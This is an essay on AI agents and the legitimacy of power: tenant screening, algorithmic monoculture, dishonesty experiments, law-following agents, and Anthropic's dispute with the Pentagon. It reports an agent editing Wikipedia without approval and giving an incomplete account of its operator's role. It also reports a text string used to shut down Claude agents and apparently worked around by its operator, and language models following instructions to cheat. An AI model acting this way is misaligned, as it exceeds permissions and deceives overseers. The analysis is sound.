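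The paper proposes having recognised public institutions adopt the important rules, publishing rules and reasons in forms people already know how to use, and guaranteeing an impartial review of decisions. These remedies overlap with Lazar's limits but have a different purpose, because the paper is about perceived legitimacy. It cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that presenting a policy in proper legal form made respondents in China see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Published rules and orderly procedures can therefore win acceptance for a power that the people under it never authorized.

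### The agent that edited Wikipedia

In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned an AI agent that had its owner's backing. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, used the account TomWikiAssist. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), its owner, Bryan Jacobs, told the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia was missing important material and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. In the blog post *The Interrogation* (2026), TomWikiAssist wrote that Jacobs had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles itself, and that Jacobs had not reviewed its edits before they went live.

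The fullest independent account is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The agent started editing in the first week of March and created several articles, mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles noticed the style and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was an AI agent, and an editor blocked the account. Wikipedia's bot policy requires automated editors to be approved, and this one was not. In its blog post, the agent accepted the block as fair.

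Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page. The agent used its page to answer questions and then to complain about the editors' conduct, including their requests for its owner's identity, although it had already volunteered his name. An administrator then removed its access to that page too. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction.

The block came before Wikipedia's broader ban on AI-written articles. The earlier guideline only forbade editors from generating new articles from scratch. On 20 March the community adopted a stricter one, which prohibits editors from using language models to write or rewrite article content, except to copyedit their own work or to translate. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it.

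Almost anyone may edit Wikipedia, so Jacobs was entitled to add the missing articles himself. Under the inheritance argument, Pattison and colleagues would start by presuming that his agent could add them for him, though their principle of proportional restriction might still let the site keep the agent out. On the democratic view, Jacobs's permission was not enough, because the edits affected what other people read and how other volunteers spent their time. Those volunteers had a public procedure for deciding which bots to accept, and his agent had not gone through it.

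The ban was also an exercise of power, and it meets some of Lazar's limits better than others. The editors applied a published rule and gave a reason for the block, but closing the talk page removed the usual place to appeal. The editors' claim to have authorized the rules is stronger than Jacobs's but still incomplete. A spokesperson for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, said that volunteers set its policies in the open. Anyone can join these discussions, but people with plenty of free time have more influence, and most readers never take part.

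The editors also struggled to find out who was responsible. The editor who had blocked the account asked the agent whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to on its own. The agent had promised on its user page to "take responsibility" for the accuracy of its work, but there was no obvious way to hold it to that. Its account of events also left out some of what Jacobs had done. An editor had twice posted a string of text designed to shut down agents based on Claude, which worked the first time but not the second. That editor searched the agent's code history and found evidence that its operator had changed the code in between. Jacobs later said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. Editors who want an audit trail of human decisions can't rely on the agent to supply it.

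An approval rule also depends on operators following it. In October, Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* that OpenAI agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without the disclosure and approval it requires of bots.

### What Ana would owe Ben

If a legislature accepted the democratic argument, it could let owners like Ana use AI agents on condition that they give applicants notice, reasons, an appeal and a human who answers for the decision. Ana could offer the same things without a law. This wouldn't give her agent democratic authorization, but it would let applicants check some of what the agent does.

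Before he applies, Ben should get a notice that gives the facts he would need for informed consent, states the agent's fixed rules, and explains how to challenge the result. Even if he has no other flat to try, he can use this information to correct an old address or explain a gap in his work history.

If the agent refuses him, Ana owes him the main reasons and the evidence behind them. He can't answer "You did not meet our criteria," but if he is told "Our records show 12 months without employment and an unpaid debt from 2023," he can explain the gap in employment and point out that the debt belongs to someone else. The reasons must be the ones that produced the refusal, not a plausible story that a language model wrote afterwards. If Ana's software can't provide them, she shouldn't let it refuse people on its own.

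Appeals would take her some time, though probably not much. If the agent refuses 300 people in a year and one in ten appeals, she has 30 cases to review, which takes ten hours at 20 minutes each. Timing is a bigger problem, because the flat may be gone before she reads Ben's reply. She could hold the flat for two days after a refusal, or offer people who win their appeals the next suitable vacancy.

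The person who hears the appeal must be able to reverse the decision. An employee who can only read out Ben's score doesn't qualify. Ana can delegate this task, but she should remain answerable for how it is done, and Ben should know her name or the name of someone who acts for her. He has no right to the flat itself, so Ana may read about the year he spent nursing his parent and still choose an applicant with a higher income, if the law allows it and she is willing to tell him so.

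## How acting at scale changes the question

Suppose Ana refuses to rent Ben her flat, but gives him clear notice, honest reasons and a proper appeal. Nine other landlords treat him equally well and also refuse him. Each refusal may be legitimate on its own. But if all ten landlords use the same screening agent, Ben has received the same assessment ten times. Together, the landlords have shut him out of the local housing market, which none of them could have done alone and nobody authorized them to do.

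### The case against a shared model

Suppose ten landlords each refuse 30% of applicants. If they decide independently, all ten will refuse about six applicants in a million (0.3 to the tenth power). If they share one model and one cut-off score, all ten will refuse the same 30%. Real markets fall somewhere in between, because even landlords who decide separately look at the same credit histories.

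Researchers call the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that it can turn a merely foolish criterion into a serious moral problem. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A landlord who uses a pointless criterion, such as rejecting everyone who applies on a Tuesday, doesn't normally wrong the people rejected.
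2. If most landlords adopt the same criterion, those people lose access to much of the housing market.
3. Excluding people from so much of something so important needs a justification.
4. A pointless criterion can't provide one, since it doesn't even serve the landlords who use it.

Even a useful criterion might not justify excluding people on this scale. Ana may earn slightly more by avoiding people with gaps in their employment, but her profit is a weak reason for keeping carers with such gaps out of every flat in a city. Creel has since added that the people excluded could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer of them. As that alternative, she prefers that each firm add some randomness to its choices.

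Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of places matters more than the number of approvals. Suppose 100 people apply to ten landlords who have seven flats each. Seventy people find a home and 30 don't, however the landlords choose. If the landlords judge separately, at least one of them approves almost every applicant, but there are still only 70 flats. If they share a ranking, rejection by one landlord doesn't mean rejection by all, because the first landlord's seven favourites have already taken flats when the second one chooses.

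Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared model is more likely than separate ones to shut out a whole racial group. A shared model would do so if it ranked everyone in the group at the bottom. But separate models can also leave a group out, even if none is that biased, because someone who comes second on every list can still miss every flat. Investigators can also detect discrimination more easily in one model than in the combined effects of ten.

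This is a good answer to the claim that a shared model must leave more people without homes, but it works less well if landlords would rather keep a flat empty than accept someone below the cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan say that assuming a fixed cut-off amounts to assuming there are more places when the models differ, and they see no evidence for that in employment. In housing, whether the assumption holds may depend on how long an owner can afford to leave a flat empty.

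A shared model can also make the same people lose repeatedly. Suppose the 100 applicants all have to move three times. If each round works like a fresh lottery, 2.7% of them miss out every time. If one unchanged model ranks them in the same order each time, the same 30% do. In both cases 30 people go without a flat in each round, but with the unchanged model Ben is always one of them.

Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about information more convincing. Different models detect different patterns, and some accept unfamiliar candidates despite the uncertainty. If one landlord in ten accepts people who took a year off to care for a relative, she learns whether they pay their rent, which nobody would learn if all ten rejected them. In theory, a single model could combine the judgments of many models, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could do this in practice.

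*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a theoretical study of a hiring market, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. That is some reassurance, but overall welfare can hold steady while the same people keep bearing the losses.

### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first study to follow real applicants across many employers that used one supplier's algorithms. The supplier, pymetrics, had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, a model compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff and either recommended them or didn't. The data cover about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

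Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had rejected that share, independently of the others, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected by all ten. Some positions were much harder to get than others, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected rate of being rejected everywhere from each position's rejection rate. More people were rejected everywhere than this predicted, however many positions they applied to.

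The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every company about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. The contrast is suggestive, but the earlier researchers had made their invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants vary more, and some might do badly with any sensible employer, so part of the 4% could reflect shared standards rather than shared software.

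In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers then considered only jobs that similar applicants had sought. Someone would need to apply to 25 of those to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

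These models judged game scores, whereas Ana's agent would probably use a large language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Ten landlords could therefore buy from ten suppliers and still turn away many of the same people. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion from hiring. It contrasts this with a study of hiring by people, in which racial discrimination varied greatly between employers, so a Black applicant who met one prejudiced employer might be treated more fairly by the next.

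### The power of the supplier

Employers had little control over the pymetrics models. Their main influence was choosing which current staff the models learned from. The supplier chose the games, the traits they measured and the method of turning play into a score. An employer that disliked those choices could stop using the service, but it couldn't easily build its own.

Lazar, like Stone and Mittelstadt, uses the COMPAS risk tool to show how much power a supplier can gain this way. In the past, anyone who wanted to influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions had to go through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, which made COMPAS, could do it by telling the company's engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. One definition might require a given score to predict the same rate of reoffending in every racial group, while another might require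 the tool to wrongly label harmless people as dangerous equally often in each group. When the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, an imperfect tool generally can't satisfy both definitions, so somebody has to choose between them.

Lazar adds that small effects on individuals can amount to a great deal of power when one person controls enough of them. Suppose Ana's supplier screens 400,000 applications a year and slightly increases the weight its model gives to gaps in employment. If this changes one decision in 100, it changes 4,000 a year. About three of Ana's 300 applications would have a different result, and she probably wouldn't notice.

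It is hard to find anyone who authorized the supplier to make that change for the whole city. Each landlord agreed to use the software for her own flats. Together, their permissions give the supplier a right to choose tenants for many flats, but no landlord had a right to decide how a city treats carers, so none could pass that right on.

We don't usually say that a lawyer who drafts a standard lease holds power over tenants, even though thousands of landlords may use the form and a single clause can affect all their tenants. The supplier is less like that lawyer than it might claim, partly because Ana can't change a weighting she doesn't know about, while a landlord can read the lease and cross out a clause she dislikes. The comparison would be much closer if the supplier published its main criteria and let owners change them.

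The supplier can gain power over Ana too. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) predicts that the first successful agents will be *platform agents*, which large internet companies, or companies that hope to become large, control and design for their own benefit. Such a company could steer users towards products it favoured. It could also build its own rules into the agent, so that the agent wouldn't do things the company disliked, even if the user wanted them done. The longer Ana used the agent, the more information it would hold about her and the harder it would be to switch to another. She might end up managing her flats only in the ways the agent allowed.

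### Limits that effort used to set

Agents can also cause trouble by making it easy to do something that used to take effort, even if they don't share a model or a supplier. Suppose 1,000 people in Ben's city want a flat and each of them applies to ten. Landlords receive 10,000 applications, which take 1,000 hours to read at six minutes each. Then everyone gets an agent that applies to 200 flats. Reading the applications now takes 20,000 hours, so landlords who used to read them hand the job to software. Every applicant had a right to apply, and none of them meant to end human review.

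Employers in the pymetrics data were already receiving an average of 2,404 applications per position, which Bommasani and colleagues consider too many for people to review. Correlated refusals make the problem worse, because someone turned down by ten landlords has good reason to apply to 100 more.

Websites face a similar problem with traffic. Pattison and colleagues heard from platforms that an agent answering one person's question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor. For now, these agents account for only a small part of the load. By one estimate, bots that collect training data for AI models produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. The estimate covers only sites that use the internet company Cloudflare. Pattison and colleagues would let websites block the data-collecting bots, since no user sent them.

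American courts have had to decide how much automated traffic is too much. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a company that compiled listings from auction sites to stop running its crawler on eBay, where it made up about 1.5% of daily traffic. The court treated the crawling as trespass to chattels, or interference with someone else's movable property, here eBay's computers. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against a man who had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of Intel employees, because he had not damaged or impaired the company's servers.

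A crawler that makes up 1.5% of the traffic probably doesn't slow a large site much. Fifty crawlers of that size would add about three-quarters as much traffic as all the other visitors combined. The best reason to stop the first one is therefore that others could claim the same right. If we ask only whether this crawler did any damage, as *Hamidi* suggests, we may have to wait until the site has slowed badly, and then no single crawler will be responsible.

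Pattison and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty. Under their principle of proportional restriction, the people who run a website can cite evidence about a whole class of agents without proving that each one is harmful. They accept that one TomWikiAssist didn't greatly burden Wikipedia, but hundreds might overwhelm the volunteers who check new articles. The principle still helps only people who control a website, so it doesn't help Ben, who doesn't control one.

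### Unequal agents

When both sides have agents, one side's agent may be better than the other's. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested language models by having one, as buyer, haggle with another, as seller, over the price of real consumer products. Pattison and colleagues cite it among the early evidence that the side with the weaker agent tends to lose.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents posted offers and bargained on the office messaging system without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Opus or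 one that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees didn't know about this difference until they had answered a survey. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their things and exchanged them.

Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. Both differences were more than a fifth of the median price, which was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did, with the same owner and buyer both times. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale.

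The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for the deals Opus made. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. This is a clear example of perceived legitimacy not matching the facts, but it is little evidence of how often that happens elsewhere, because the participants were volunteers who worked together and were trading cheap things they could do without.

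A Haiku buyer's disadvantage was about 12% of the average price. The same gap would matter much more in rents, where 12% of £1,000 a month comes to £1,440 a year. Nobody has shown that the gap would carry over to rents, but large landlords can usually afford better software than their tenants. Each lease might look fair to the person who signed it, even if the leases together moved money steadily from tenants to owners.

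### Setting rents together

Agents on the same side of a market can also work together, with or without their owners' knowledge. American competition law forbids landlords from agreeing on rents. But if they all give the same company their confidential figures and follow its software's recommendations, they may end up charging the rents they would have agreed on, without ever speaking to one another.

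The US Justice Department made this kind of allegation in 2024 when it sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to large landlords. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that RealPage had accepted. The software would no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement avoided a ruling on whether landlords who follow the same software's recommendations have in effect made an agreement.

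The remedy changes what the shared software may learn from and leaves each landlord free to set a rent. That seems right if the complaint is about coordination, because any wrong would lie in how the landlords' decisions depend on one another. Ana may charge £1,000 for a flat because she thinks it is worth that much, and no one could tell from the rent alone whether she set it independently.

### Agents that work for Ben

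So far, agents have mostly strengthened people who already had power. Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents could do the opposite if ordinary people had their own *agent advocates*. An advocate would act only for its user and run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that no platform could watch or redirect it.

Their argument starts with the source of platforms' power. A platform stands between buyers and sellers, or between writers and readers, and decides what each side can see and do. Both sides put up with this because finding each other would otherwise take too much work. If each side had a capable advocate, the two could deal directly, or at least compare platforms and leave a bad one. Advocates could also combine messages and posts from different services, which would make it easier to leave a platform without losing touch with everyone on it.

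An advocate could also help with correlated refusals. Ben knows only that ten landlords turned him down. If 300 rejected applicants had agents that could compare their results, the agents might discover that the same supplier had screened every applicant and that many had taken time off to care for a relative. They could then make a joint complaint, which would be far too much work for 300 strangers to organise themselves. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to help people find shared grievances like this one, and to give people who can't now afford lawyers or brokers the kind of help they provide.

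This is a persuasive reason not to let platforms decide which agents may exist, but it is less persuasive as a prediction. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal, that a company that starts by building advocates may later find platform agents more profitable, and that earlier attempts to decentralize the internet have often failed. They think advocates would need a lot of public support, including access to computing power, capable models that the platforms don't own, and laws to stop platforms from shutting advocates out.

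Kapoor and colleagues also accept that advocates wouldn't solve problems that arise between agents, such as collusion or failures that spread from one to another. Inequality between agents is another such problem, and they suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability. This might work for someone selling a bicycle, but Ben can't realistically rule out every landlord with better software than his. Even if everyone had an equally good advocate, there would still be only 70 flats for 100 people.

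### The act, the policy, the model and the system

Whether legitimate acts can add up to an illegitimate power depends partly on whether we judge a single refusal, the landlord's policy behind it, the model that many landlords share, or the whole system of landlords, suppliers and laws.

Measuring outcomes at the wrong level can hide a problem. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second rate is about 90% of the first, and American guidelines generally call for scrutiny only below 80%. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions fell below that line for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Correlated refusals carry the reverse risk, because each landlord's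 30% refusal rate looks reasonable until someone counts the people whom all ten have refused.

The theories of legitimacy don't all judge the same thing, so they disagree about what changes when ten landlords share a model.

| Basis of legitimacy | What it mainly judges | What it implies if ten landlords share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited entitlement | Each act done for a principal | Every refusal can be as legitimate as the landlord's own would have been, and nothing in the theory adds them up |
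| Consent | What each person agreed to, and what else they could have done | Ben's agreement to screening counts for less, because he can't avoid it |
| Normal justification thesis | Directives to a particular person | Ten refusals give Ben no more of a directive than one did, so the model gains no authority over him |
| Public justification | Rules and major institutions | Screening across a city needs reasons that applicants could accept, even if one landlord's choices don't |
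| Democratic authorization | Who holds a power and on what terms | The supplier needs the community's permission, which a landlord's right to choose her tenants doesn't provide |

The inheritance argument is weakest here. It was never meant to assess a whole market, but people who rely on it may conclude that if every act is acceptable, there is nothing left to object to. The city's carers still can't find a flat, and no landlord's entitlement justifies a software company making that decision.

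A supplier that can change ten landlords' decisions by adjusting one weighting holds a power, in Lazar's sense, even if it never makes the adjustment. If ten landlords independently dislike employment gaps, carers will also struggle, but we wouldn't normally say that anyone holds illegitimate power over them. Someone defending the inheritance argument might call the combined effect bad luck, which seems right for the independent landlords but not for the supplier.

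Ana's refusal doesn't become illegitimate merely because a landlord across town bought the same software. She may not know what other landlords use, and she couldn't stop them from using it. Lazar allows the powerful to account either for individual decisions or for the systems that produce them, depending on what is at stake and what is feasible. Both kinds of account matter for Ben. Ana can answer for the decision on his file and for her minimum income, but only the supplier can explain the weight its model gives to a year out of work. No landlord knows how many people all ten have refused, but a regulator could require suppliers to report that number.

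Ana can still make a difference by herself. If she stops using the shared model and judges applicants independently, while the other nine landlords keep using it, the share of applicants all ten refuse falls from 30% to 9%.

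## What an agent should do when an authorized task may be illegitimate

Suppose Ana now tells her agent not to renew the lease of any tenant who has complained in the past year. Carla, who rents one of the flats, has twice reported damp, and her lease ends in two months. The agent has permission to refuse renewals, but refusing Carla's would punish her for asking for a repair, and other tenants would learn not to complain.

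Many places forbid landlords from retaliating against tenants who report unsafe conditions. Others offer little protection, or protect only tenants who complain to a public authority. Ana's instruction may be illegal, lawful or hard to classify, depending on where Carla lives and whom she told.

### The dilemma of obedience and refusal

An agent could follow every authorized instruction, or it could refuse those it considers illegitimate. Both policies run into trouble:

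1. Some authorized instructions exercise power illegitimately.
2. An agent that follows every authorized instruction will carry those out too.
3. An agent that refuses whenever it judges a power illegitimate decides which powers other people may use.
4. Nobody has given the agent, or the company that trained it, the right to decide that.
5. So an agent that always obeys can become the means of illegitimate power, and one that refuses on its own judgment exercises a power it has no right to.

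Powerful people have always needed others to carry out their orders. A human letting clerk might have argued with Ana, put off writing the letter or warned Carla. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call agents that will break the law for their principals "AI henchmen". They expect such agents to follow unlawful orders more readily than human officials would, making a government staffed largely by them more prone to tyranny.

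An agent's good judgment would not entitle it to overrule people. Estlund calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026).

But the third premise is weaker than it looks. If the agent declines to write to Carla, Ana can still write the letter herself. A decorator who won't paint an insulting slogan on a shop hasn't taken control of the shop. Refusal becomes more like a veto when the principal has no practical alternative, as when a few developers have trained every available agent to decline the same tasks.

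### How readily people and machines cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what happens when people can hand a dishonest task to a machine. In the basic task, participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it in one of three ways.

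| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share of participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
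| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. People who turned the dial towards profit didn't have to tell the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them avoid it.

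The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions. The machine agents were the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A further study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

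Across the two tasks, human agents followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models followed about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance with requests to cheat but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited misreporting the die rolls, and the researchers attached it to the user's own instruction. To use this method widely, a developer would have to foresee every way a user might cheat.

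Companies released these four models in 2023 and 2024 and have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to current agents. Within the study, the newer models were harder to restrain than GPT-4, the oldest. The findings about people are likely to last longer, because users can give a current agent a vague goal just as easily. However, the sums were tiny. Lying about a die roll is also clearly wrong, so the experiments are much weaker evidence about tasks that are only doubtful.

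They do suggest one way Ana could get rid of Carla without ordering it. If she told the agent to make renewals as profitable as possible, it might find that tenants who report damp cost more, and not renew their leases. An agent that checked only its instructions would find nothing wrong, so it needs to check its own plans as well.

### Obedience within the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They consider this most important in high-stakes work such as government.

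This proposal answers much of the complaint that agents have no right to refuse. If Carla's city bans retaliation and the agent declines to help, it is applying a rule that elected representatives made. Users have more reason to object when a developer trains its own ethical views into a model. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and refused to draw a white couple but would draw couples of other races. Many people concluded that the company was imposing its employees' politics. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people agree more about where to find the law than about ethics, and that courts can settle disputes over its meaning.

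Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, make a similar case but treat the law as a "lower bound" that other safeguards should supplement. They describe an approach in which agents follow the rules that would bind a human doing the same thing, whether or not those rules legally apply to software. Ana's agent would then have to respect a housing law that mentions only landlords and their employees.

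The agent would still need to interpret the law. Suppose the city protects tenants who complain to "the authorities", and Carla wrote only to Ana. The agent would have to decide whether that counts, and if it relied entirely on its own reading, it might reach a very odd conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance that someone would bribe the judge or hide evidence. But many rules, especially those that bind governments, are unlikely ever to reach a court. And if every agent followed the latest ruling, a single trial judge could change how all of them behave. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first.

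If the law doesn't address a task, an agent constrained only by law does what Ana says. A defender can reply that legislators often leave people free on purpose, and that an agent that filled every gap with its own ethics would take that freedom away. This reply is good when legislators have considered the question, but less convincing when they never imagined that a landlord could, in a few minutes, search ten years of messages from every tenant and pick out the complaints.

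Unjust laws are a more serious problem. If a law ordered landlords to evict tenants of one religion, an agent that always followed the law would send the eviction notices. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect and that agents may need other constraints too. They also think agents should probably be able to break some laws in some circumstances, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. Their argument relies on how a republic makes its laws, so it gives an agent much less reason to obey a dictator's decrees.

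### Refusing clear wrongs and asking about the rest

A developer could add a short list of clear wrongs that the agent won't commit even where the law permits or requires them, such as helping to evict people because of their religion. The agent would take doubtful cases back to its principal.

The agent should ask Ana what she meant by "complaint", since asking takes very little power away from anyone. The word might cover a report of damp, a demand for a new kitchen or abuse shouted at a plumber, and she may have been thinking only of the abuse.

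A question can also make Ana face what she is asking for. The agent might tell her that both of Carla's complaints were about damp, and ask whether she wants to end the lease for that reason. In the die experiments, people were far more honest when they had to spell out the rules than when they could turn a dial. Köbis and colleagues didn't test machines that ask questions, so this evidence is only suggestive. But they do recommend avoiding designs that let people easily claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

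The weakness of asking Ana is that she is the person who wants Carla gone. Her answer can settle what she wants, but not whether she is entitled to it. If she says yes and the agent complies, asking her has not helped Carla. Ana would also learn to approve everything without reading it if the agent asked too many questions.

Someone also has to decide which wrongs are clear. Many landlords once thought it acceptable to reject tenants because of their race, and a modern developer will have blind spots too. A short, published list of clear wrongs would limit the developer's influence, and owners could read it before they buy. One possible test is whether anyone could reasonably defend the act to the people it affects. Punishing Carla for reporting damp probably fails, since she needs a dry bedroom and Ana can't fix a problem she doesn't know about. A general preference for tenants who do small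 repairs themselves is easier to defend, so the result depends heavily on how the agent describes what Ana is doing.

### Duties to the people affected

Lawyers and auditors work for paying clients but also have duties to other people. Kolt and colleagues point out that a lawyer has to reconcile obligations to the client, the firm and the legal system. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to lie to outsiders about important facts or to help a client commit fraud. They also allow a lawyer to withdraw if a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. Auditors owe outsiders more than lawyers do. Although a company pays for its own audit, investors rely on the auditor to say whether the accounts are sound, even if the company would prefer to hide a problem.

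On this model, Ana's agent would have some duties directly to Carla. It might have to give her the real reason for the refusal or tell her how to challenge it. These duties would be valuable because Carla can't see Ana's instructions and Ana may not want to reveal them. They also wouldn't depend on the agent's private opinion of Ana. A profession publishes its rules, so clients can learn them before they hire anyone.

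AI agents, however, don't belong to a profession. Most lawyers have a strong reason to follow the rules because breaking them can end their right to practise, but an agent has no livelihood to lose. If the developer writes the agent's duties, the developer decides how far a product that Ana pays for will act against her wishes. She might respond by telling the agent less or switching to one with fewer such duties. Riedl and Desai note that malicious users can look for base models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests, though running one takes suitable hardware and technical skill. An agent could also misread a joke in Ana's messages, tell Carla that Ana was retaliating, and start a legal dispute over nothing.

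These objections are strong against a duty to volunteer information but much weaker against a duty not to deceive. The agent can keep Ana's plans confidential and still refuse to tell Carla that the building is up for sale when it isn't. It can do this without a theory of what landlords owe tenants, and Ana had no right to its help with the lie. A duty to report, like an auditor's, is different because somebody has to decide what the agent should report and to whom, and a legislature is better placed than a developer to decide that.

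A duty of honesty would still apply where housing law had no rule, but it wouldn't keep Carla in her home, since Ana could end the lease and say exactly why. Professional duties don't guarantee much protection under unjust laws either, because the same society usually produces both. Lawyers have served some terrible regimes while following their profession's rules.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

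Developers can also refuse in advance, by limiting what customers may do with a model. In 2026 one such refusal led to a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The department had used special versions of Claude since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to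 help the department stop using Claude.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called these concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic still refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

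The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Its reason was that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. This is a serious democratic argument against refusal. Anthropic's best reply is that a supplier that states its limits openly and offers to leave has no veto, since the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers. The reply would be weaker if every supplier imposed the same limits.

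Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the designation it reviewed was illegal and baseless. The judge accepted that the department could choose another supplier. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's responsibility.

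On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

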